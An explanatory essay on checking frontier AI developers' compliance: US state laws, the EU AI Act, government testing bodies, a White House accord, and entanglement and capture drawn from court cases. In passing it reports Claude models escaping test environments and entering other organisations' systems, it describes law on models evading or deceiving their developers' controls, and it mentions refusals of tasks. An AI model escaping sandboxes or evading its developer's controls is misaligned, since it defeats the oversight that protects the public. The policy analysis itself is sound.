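# How Regulators Can Check AI Developers' Compliance and Stay Independent of Them

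## Who checks frontier AI developers, and against which rules

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have placed safety duties on these companies, mainly out of concern that their models could help someone build a weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape their developers' control. Several parties with very different powers now check whether the companies meet these duties: state attorneys general and emergency offices, a regulator in Brussels, government testing institutes in Washington and London, and a small industry of private evaluators and auditors.

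An official who reads only what a company publishes must trust the company about most of it. Working alongside its engineers for years would teach the official far more, but the official may also come to rely on them, see problems as they do, or hope for a job there. This kind of relationship is called entanglement, in which the checker's money, staff, information, rules or aims become tied to the company's. The concern is that entanglement will weaken the independent judgement that makes the check worth having. How far that concern applies to AI depends first on who is allowed to inspect what today.

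### Frameworks, evaluations and audits

The legal meaning of "frontier developer" is narrower than the everyday one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

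A safety framework is a plan that an AI developer writes for finding and limiting severe risks from its own models. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, describes the tests that would reveal it, and commits the company to certain safeguards once a model has that ability. The large developers began publishing these plans voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on the practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state and international rule-makers that developers should be required to implement and publish a framework. This kind of regulation is unusual because the company writes a good part of the rules that bind it.

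A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a hundred programs with hidden security flaws and count how many it manages to exploit. The count alone cannot establish that anyone has broken a rule. A rule must also set a threshold and state what a developer must do when a model reaches it.

Audits examine the company, and the auditor might never examine the model itself. California's two audit laws of 2026 define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework, whether it ran them before release, how it responded to bad results, and who signed off. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass an audit while selling a dangerous model. A developer could also fail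 because it skipped a promised test, even if its model is harmless. Audits and model evaluations also depend on each other. If a developer promises not to release a model above a certain level of ability, an auditor can confirm that it kept the promise only by trusting somebody's evaluation, and often the only evaluation is the company's own.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, comply with it, review it at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside assessors, and the dangers of using a model inside the company before release. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising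 its assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part in them.

The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

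The reasoning behind this design has a name, "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, lays it out as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while legislators who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own risk management and makes them disclose what they found. Government bodies then check the claims. (Of the people who contributed to the report, one now works at Anthropic, one at the California office that receives the companies' filings, and one, an adviser, at OpenAI. The pool of people who know this subject well is small.)

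The Act seems to rely more on trusting developers than on checking them. The state's main point of contact is the Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters. It receives reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovery. It also receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The Act gives the office no right to enter a laboratory, run a model or see the tests behind a summary. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years. A false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law only if it is material, and not if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

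The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts when it causes death or bodily injury. A model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not count, unless the model also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires companies to comply with their own published frameworks, so a court can now enforce what was only a promise. The Act also protects employees who report serious risks, which gives the state a source of evidence besides the companies' own reports. The Attorney General enforces the Act through a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which the statute caps at $1 million per violation. Ziosi and the other Carnegie contributors want California to go further by strengthening its capacity for evaluation and assessment and ensuring that the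 government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### California's audit laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which their sponsors presented as an end to self-assessment. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told reporters that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

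Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, govern who may perform an AI audit. Neither law requires a developer to have one. Under AB 1405, from January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California. They must refuse work if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier, the independent verification organization, which is a private body with a state credential. Developers have an incentive to be audited because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm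 in court.

Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of these dates forward by about a year. It also told state officials to convene experts, who had two months to recommend stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the measures they were to consider, which SB 53 appears to have left out: an independent verification organization stationed inside each frontier laboratory, outside verification of the frameworks and risk assessments that companies now file on their own authority, and a shutdown mechanism that outsiders would keep testing. The experts were also to consider widening the definition of critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

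### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows SB 53 in requiring frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but it shortens the incident reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

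Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of its duties resemble the other two states', but it adds a mandatory audit. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to judge whether it substantially complies with the Act and to assess its internal controls. Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Attorney General enforces the law, with the same $1 million and $3 million penalty caps as in New York.

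How much the state will learn from these audits is uncertain because two lawyers' summaries disagree about which documents it receives. In the account just cited, the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General receive the high-level summary and the redacted report that the company also posts for the public. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says they receive the full report. The difference matters because an official with only the public version could not tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failed test.

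Accounts of New York's law also conflict. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under the law. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, however, calls the Illinois audit the first requirement of its kind. Nobody disputes that only Illinois requires an annual audit.

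The industry's main objection during the debate in Springfield was to the annual audit. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that the state would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News reported. The complaint has some force, because an auditor who must decide whether a company "substantially" complied with a framework full of words like "appropriate" will have to exercise judgement, and two competent auditors might disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the largest developers, nevertheless supported the bill. On the day it passed the Illinois House, OpenAI also released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws.

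Each of the three state laws applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use, so in practice they bind the whole American industry and much of the foreign one. Congress could still override them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan federal draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

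### The European Union

The EU AI Act differs from the American laws in what the regulator may do when it doubts a company's compliance. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though companies with models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. A provider whose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. A code of practice spells out these duties, and a company that signs it commits to writing a safety framework much like the one California requires.

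The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), oversees compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information. If these do not settle whether the company has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can require access through a programming interface or deeper technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access as well as for breaking a substantive duty.

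For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine is $300 million, three hundred times the most that California can collect for one violation. The difference in access probably matters more than the difference in penalties. California's officials can punish a false statement if they learn of it, while the Commission's can check a developer's claims by evaluating the model themselves. But the Commission has had this power for only four months, and it is of little use without staff who can evaluate models well.

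### Testing by agreement

The two best-known government testing bodies, one American and one British, have no such rights.

The American office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office's mandate to serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Under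 the same mandate, the office that tests the companies also helps them develop voluntary standards and guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

Agreements with developers can nonetheless give evaluators access that California officials have no legal right to. By May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. But CAISI has no way to act on its findings. The agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", and a company that dislikes the process can in principle leave it.

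The companies may not feel that the arrangement is voluntary. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a framework under which the government may take up to 30 days to review a frontier model before its public release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House would not publish the details of the review and that only the companies that might take part would know them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the review requires of a model, or whether a model can pass or fail it at all. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

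CAISI's future is uncertain because it exists by executive decision, and the executive branch can rename, move or weaken it the same way. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

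The UK AI Security Institute has a similar role and has gone through less upheaval. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs its own researchers, and tests leading models before and after release with the companies' permission. As a research body rather than a regulator, it can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot demand access to a model, fine a developer or rule that one has broken the law.

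Outside the EU, officials who can punish a developer mostly see documents rather than models, and those who do see the models depend on the developers' consent. Three pending federal bills, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models.

### The White House accord

The federal government has turned to promises in the meantime. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that it recommends:

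- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that confirms the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

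The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord states that companies "should" adopt the four layers and that it "may make sense to codify" them later. She still considers it a change of direction, because administration officials had distrusted the outside groups best placed to do such reviews. Many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as a step back from the June order, towards corporate self-policing. Both readings are fair, because the accord endorses outside checks but leaves each company to arrange its own.

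The deadlines came later. Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Members of this task force met the signatories on December 3, and Hashim and colleagues report that the task force gave the companies until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. According to the White House, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to that date and will also form their internal teams by then. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same day.

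Oddly, the companies are to hire an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, although an auditor's job is to compare what a company does with some standard. The accord also lets them hire "an auditor or evaluator", although the two do different work. A firm that measures a model's hacking ability and a firm that examines the minutes of a release decision would each meet the requirement, but the board would learn quite different things from them.

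## What entanglement between a regulator and a company means

An auditor hired under the White House accord will get its fee, its access and perhaps its next contract from the company it audits. A state official on a public salary who visits the same company once a year raises less concern about independence. If that official spends five years at a desk inside the company, the concern returns, even though the company has paid the official nothing.

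A checker is entangled with a company when a lasting tie between them leaves the checker's judgement no longer separate from the company's. The judgement may still be correct. An auditor who fears losing a client may write an honest report, but can no longer weigh only the evidence, because the verdict also has consequences for the auditor. A practical test is to ask what the checker stands to lose by reaching one verdict rather than the other, apart from being wrong.

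### The five channels

A checker can be tied to a company through any of these channels without the others:

- Money. The company pays the checker, or influences whether somebody else does. Illinois will create this tie every year, because its law makes each large developer hire its own auditor.
- Staff. People move between the two organisations, or hope to. In July 2026 the head of AI safety at the Commerce Department's testing center was Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The same article describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. It would be hard to recruit such people without also recruiting their former colleagues' trust and habits of mind.
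- Information. The checker learns what the company chooses to show, and expects to need its cooperation again. The center's voluntary testing agreements work like this.
- Jointly written rules. The company helps to write the standard that the checker applies. An official who has spent a year drafting a standard with a company's engineers may be slow to admit that the standard was a bad one.
- Shared aims. The checker takes on a goal of the company's that can pull against an honest finding.

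Shared aims need the most care, because every regulator has some aims in common with the industry it regulates. Some are unobjectionable, such as the wish of both airlines and aviation inspectors to keep planes in the air. The AI testing center is a more troubling example. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) compares the center's original mission with the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it in June 2025. The center was first meant to advance the science of AI safety together with academia and civil society. Under Lutnick, it was also meant to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. An office with that task has a reason to regret any finding that would damage an American model's reputation abroad.

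### Contact, conflicts of interest, capture and dependence

Contact alone does not entangle a regulator with a company. A fire inspector can visit a laboratory every year for decades, talk to the same building manager each time, and still lose nothing by reporting a blocked exit.

A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome. An inspector who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if the two have never been in touch, and can end it by selling the shares. Entanglement usually belongs to the organisation, so a new inspector inherits it. California's new rules for AI auditors deal mainly with conflicts of interest. They would probably not cover an auditor who had no such conflict but had relied on one company's explanations for ten years.

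Entanglement differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Entanglement can grow without anyone trying to influence regulation, through the ordinary habits of people who work together. An industry can also capture a regulator without having close contact with it, for example by persuading a legislature to pass a weak law.

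Expertise dependence means that a regulator cannot reach a verdict without a company's knowledge, tools or access. It often leads to entanglement, but whether it does depends on whether the company is free to withhold that help. The European Commission may need a developer's engineers to explain a model, but it can fine the developer for refusing access. The American testing center needs similar help and cannot impose such fines, so it has more reason to keep the developer happy.

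### How American judges came to worry about entanglement

American judges spent almost thirty years arguing about how much inspection is too much, in cases about churches and religious schools. The cases interpret the Establishment Clause, the part of the First Amendment that forbids any law "respecting an establishment of religion", so they do not govern AI companies. Entanglement was one part of a three-part test that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. The cases are still worth reading because the judges had to decide what, if anything, was wrong with real inspection schemes.

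The idea of entanglement took shape in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walz v. Tax Commission of the City of New York* (1970). A property owner argued that the city's tax exemption for churches forced other taxpayers to contribute to religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger upheld the exemption. He wrote that the Court had to make sure a law did not produce "an excessive government entanglement with religion", and called this test "inescapably one of degree". Some involvement was unavoidable, since churches receive police and fire protection like everyone else. Taxing churches would involve the state more deeply than exempting them, because officials would have to value church property and sometimes seize it for unpaid taxes.

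Burger also declined to defend the exemption by pointing to churches' charitable work. That defense would require officials to keep judging how much the work was worth, which would create "a kind of continuing day-to-day relationship". On this view, a vague standard entangles the state more than a simple one because officials have to keep interpreting it.

A year later, in *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court used the idea to strike down two state laws. Rhode Island paid a salary supplement of up to 15% to teachers of non-religious subjects in private schools, and the roughly 250 teachers who had applied all worked in Catholic ones. Pennsylvania reimbursed private schools for the cost of teaching subjects such as mathematics and physical science, and had contracts with 1,181 of them. Both states forbade using the money for religious teaching, so they had to check how it was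 used.

Burger, again writing for the majority, thought the checking itself was the problem. Ensuring that the teachers obeyed would take "comprehensive, discriminating, and continuing state surveillance". States could lawfully lend textbooks to religious schools, because an official can read a textbook and know what is in it, but "unlike a book, a teacher cannot be inspected once". Burger added that the money made the problem worse, because governments that pay continuing subsidies nearly always end up supervising the recipients. Pennsylvania's auditors would have to go through a school's accounts and decide which expenses were religious.

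An evaluator can test a fixed copy of an AI model and, if in doubt, test the same copy again. But whether a company keeps its promises about security or internal use depends on people's conduct, which can change soon after an inspection.

Justice Byron White, who would have upheld the Rhode Island law, replied that the majority had created "an insoluble paradox". In his view, a state could not pay for lessons in which teachers might preach, but if it made the teachers promise not to preach and enforced the promise, it would lose because the enforcement was entanglement.

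White's second objection, which turned out to matter more, was about evidence. The trial court had heard teachers testify that they kept religion out of their lessons, and had found that religious values did not necessarily affect what they taught. Officials had needed to separate a school's religious spending from its other spending only once, at a non-Catholic school. White complained that the majority had relied on its own suppositions about what would happen in the classrooms. His paradox holds only if enforcing the promise takes heavy surveillance. If light checks are enough, the state can pay for the lessons, enforce the promise and stay reasonably separate.

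### The same monthly visits, forbidden and then allowed

Starting in 1966, New York City used federal money to send public employees into private schools, most of them religious, to teach remedial reading and mathematics to poor children who had fallen behind. The city took many precautions, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agostini v. Felton* (1997) lists in detail. The teachers were volunteers, and a large majority worked in schools of a religion other than their own. Most moved between schools and spent fewer than five days a week at any one school. They answered only to supervisors in the public system, used their own materials and could not teach jointly with the school's staff. The city checked on them only lightly, with a field supervisor trying to make at least one unannounced visit to each classroom every month.

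Six taxpayers sued. The appeals court acknowledged that the programme had "done so much good and little, if any, detectable harm" but held that precedent required it to rule against the programme. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, five to four, in *Aguilar v. Felton* (1985). Justice William Brennan wrote that the programme would require "a permanent and pervasive state presence" in the schools. He also counted everyday cooperation as entanglement, because public and religious staff had to settle timetables and rooms together and the teachers had to share information about their pupils. Justice Lewis Powell, concurring, agreed with the appeals court that the surveillance was excessive even if it had succeeded in keeping religion out.

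Justice William Rehnquist called this a "Catch-22" because the state had to supervise the aid, and the supervision then counted against it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the majority had greatly exaggerated how much supervision the programme needed.

The city moved its teachers out of the religious schools. It leased rooms and bused children to them, and it parked vans fitted out as classrooms near the schools. These alternatives cost more than $100 million over the next decade or so. O'Connor had expected about 20,000 poor children in the city to lose some of their help.

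In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed itself by five votes to four, with O'Connor writing for the majority. It upheld the same programme it had struck down in 1985, with the same monthly visits. The Court refused to treat the cost of the vans as a new fact, because everybody had foreseen it in 1985.

In 1985 the Court's majority had presumed that public employees who worked inside a religious school would be tempted to teach religion, and therefore had to be watched closely. The Court dropped that presumption in a 1993 case about a sign-language interpreter at a Catholic high school, so it no longer had a reason to insist on pervasive monitoring, as the excerpts in Education Week's *Court* (1997) set out. O'Connor noted that nothing in the record suggested that unannounced monthly visits were "insufficient to prevent or to detect" religious teaching.

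How much surveillance a rule needs therefore depends partly on how sure the state must be that people are obeying it. *Lemon* required the state to be "certain", but inspectors who visit a classroom on some days can't be certain what the teacher says on the others. O'Connor thought a decent chance of catching a violation was enough.

Two differences make it risky to apply her reasoning directly to AI developers. She agreed to trust teachers who worked for the state and had nothing to gain by promoting a school's religion, whereas a developer's employees work for the company, and they often hold shares in it and want its next model to ship. *Agostini* therefore gives better grounds for trusting a public inspector inside a company than for trusting the company.

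The other difference is how the Court treated a lack of known violations. In a companion case to *Aguilar*, about similar classes in Grand Rapids, Michigan, it dismissed this lack as evidence, because pupils, parents and school officials might not notice religious teaching or might have little reason to report it. In *Agostini* it counted the lack of known violations in the programme's favour. The earlier approach seems wiser for AI, at least for what happens inside a company before it releases a model, because few outsiders could have seen a violation there.

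### The argument against close checks

White's paradox and Rehnquist's Catch-22 have a close relative in the regulation of AI:

1. A check worth having needs deep and continuing access to the developer.
2. Deep and continuing access entangles the checker with the developer.
3. Entanglement weakens the check.

Therefore, a check worth having tends to weaken itself.

The argument gives a reason to expect close checks to get worse with time, but it does not settle whether they end up worse than distant ones. An inspector who has had years of access and grown somewhat too friendly may still find more than a stranger who reads the company's website.

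Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject or weaken one of the premises. In *Agostini*, O'Connor in effect disputed the first, because she thought brief surprise visits were enough. The precautions in New York bear on the second, because a teacher who moves between schools, reports only to public supervisors and keeps her own materials has fewer ties to any one school than a permanent colleague would, although Brennan did not find this persuasive in 1985.

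The church cases provide almost no evidence on the third premise. The majority in *Aguilar* objected to entanglement itself as an intrusion on religious freedom, however well the supervisors did their job. The justices did not base their objection in any of these opinions on a fear that New York's supervisors would become lenient with the schools they visited. There is no comparable constitutional reason to keep the state away from a software company. Entanglement with a developer is a problem chiefly if it makes the checks less accurate or less likely to lead to action, and only evidence about real inspectors can establish that.

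### When the tester reports to the White House

The definition is harder to apply when a checker comes under the control of somebody other than the company. Officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials quoted in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026. About six months before the October plan to move three of the center's officials, Lutnick had already invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center, Reuters reported. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

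Some critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House would alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center would benefit from both, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director.

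The center now reports to the White House, which is not a developer. If the president's staff suppressed a report to avoid bad press, the center would have lost its political independence, and the public would be no better informed than if a company had suppressed it. But calling this entanglement would confuse two problems that need different remedies. For example, a fixed term might protect a director from the president but do nothing about a director's reliance on a company for access.

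A company can still influence the checker indirectly, through the political officials who control it. The administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, that decision came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including several business leaders. The center appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but the test results seem to have made little difference.

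The White House does not always favor the companies, though. In April 2026 it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the center. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The removal ended a staff tie between the center and a company it tests, which someone who favors strict separation might welcome, but the reason had little to do with the center's independence. The reporting line is therefore best described as political control, and whether a company gains influence through it depends on the company's standing with the White House at the time.

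The center's direct ties to developers fit the definition better, and some developers have added to those ties. When the White House tightened its control of the center in June, OpenAI was among the companies that spoke to officials about preserving the center's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may well have good reasons, since the center employs civilian specialists whom the companies know, and analysts expected developers to worry that security officials would delay their releases. But an office that survives partly because a company lobbied for it could lose that company's support by angering it, even if the lobbying was sincere.

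Outsiders now have little chance of telling whether any of this has affected the center's judgement. The Hindustan Times reported that in June Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect. In November it was still publishing none. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have found no problems, reported them in secret, or played them down.

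### The Pentagon as customer, opponent and overseer

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began as a customer of Anthropic. The military used Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which draws on Al Jazeera. In February, Anthropic refused Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to lift its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

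In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. It normally keeps that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and the label can bar military contractors from using a designated company's products. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California threw out one as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

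The appeals court majority's reasoning matters for AI oversight generally. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the government argued Anthropic could manipulate its own software. The government dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this to ClaudeGov, the version for official use, after deployment. The judges found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times when Claude had supposedly refused tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved these problems. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse.

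The Pentagon is also becoming an overseer. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, which set the deadline for Anthropic and the accord's other signatories to hire outside auditors. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) covers the interview and cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic collapsed.

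Whether such pressure counts as entanglement depends on whom the idea is supposed to protect. The judges in the church cases would have counted it. They wanted to keep church and state out of each other's affairs, and Brennan complained in *Aguilar* that religious schools had to obey city officials' decisions about what counted as a religious symbol. A concurring opinion in *Lemon* quotes the testimony of a Rhode Island teacher who had stopped praying with his class for fear of losing the subsidy.

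This definition is too broad for the regulation of AI. Every fine or order to withdraw a model puts pressure on a company, so if pressure counted as entanglement, only a regulator that never enforced anything could be free of it. The definition used here is meant to protect the checker's judgement, so the state's pressure on a firm does not count by itself. A designation made to punish a company for speaking out, as the California judge found one of these to be, is an abuse of power that courts can stop on other grounds.

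The Pentagon's customer relationship with Anthropic does count as entanglement. In January the Pentagon had a motive to be too lenient, because a finding that Claude was unsafe would have deprived it of a tool it was using in secret operations. By November it had a motive to be too harsh, because a finding that Anthropic was trustworthy would have undercut its position in court. Its officials could not judge the company on the evidence alone in either month. Entanglement can therefore bias a checker in either direction, though most discussion assumes that it makes the checker lenient.

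Pressure can still weaken checks by making companies less willing to promise safety limits. California enforces whatever a developer writes in its safety framework, so a company that expects a powerful customer to punish it for its limits has a reason to write down fewer of them. The restrictions that Anthropic defended were safety limits it had chosen itself. The appeals court counted Anthropic's ability to update a model against it, but developers also need that ability to repair a dangerous model. Anthropic has so far kept its restrictions, and it puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business.

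## Regulatory capture and how it arises

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than entanglement, and it is harder to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the Harvard scholars who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought people made the accusation too easily, often with no more evidence than that a company liked a rule. By their standard, an accuser must show that regulation shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, that the industry acted to shift it, and that the industry intended the result. The accuser must also state what the public interest required, clearly enough that others can dispute it.

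Few accusations of capture meet this standard. Lobbying is easy to document, but it often fails. A weak rule might come from a captured legislature, or from one that sincerely feared damaging a new industry. Any evidence of intent tends to be in private emails.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. In arguments about AI, people who allege capture often conclude that the government should not regulate, but that conclusion follows only if the capture is strong.

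### Why an industry may want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) analyzed regulation in terms of supply and demand. An industry may want a subsidy, help in fixing prices, limits on substitutes for its product, or a rule that keeps new competitors out. Politicians can supply all of these, and in return they want votes, donations and jobs after they leave office. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years (Townhall, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026).

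Stigler argued that customers put up with such rules, despite paying for them and greatly outnumbering the companies, because small groups organize more easily than large ones. He took this idea from Mancur Olson, an economist who studied collective action, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and gives the $100 million to five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year, so it has a strong reason to lobby for the rule, but few customers would spend an afternoon fighting it to save $1.

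Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. People associate the phrase with him because he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". ProMarket calls this line an overclaim, and it seems too strong, since many industries have spent heavily to fight the rules that bind them.

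Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, makes the milder claim that a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The Food and Drug Administration makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the cost of that far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 made banking safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Neither case is capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard without evidence that large drug companies or banks sought the rules to reduce competition. But the rules still reduce competition, and AI regulation could easily do the same.

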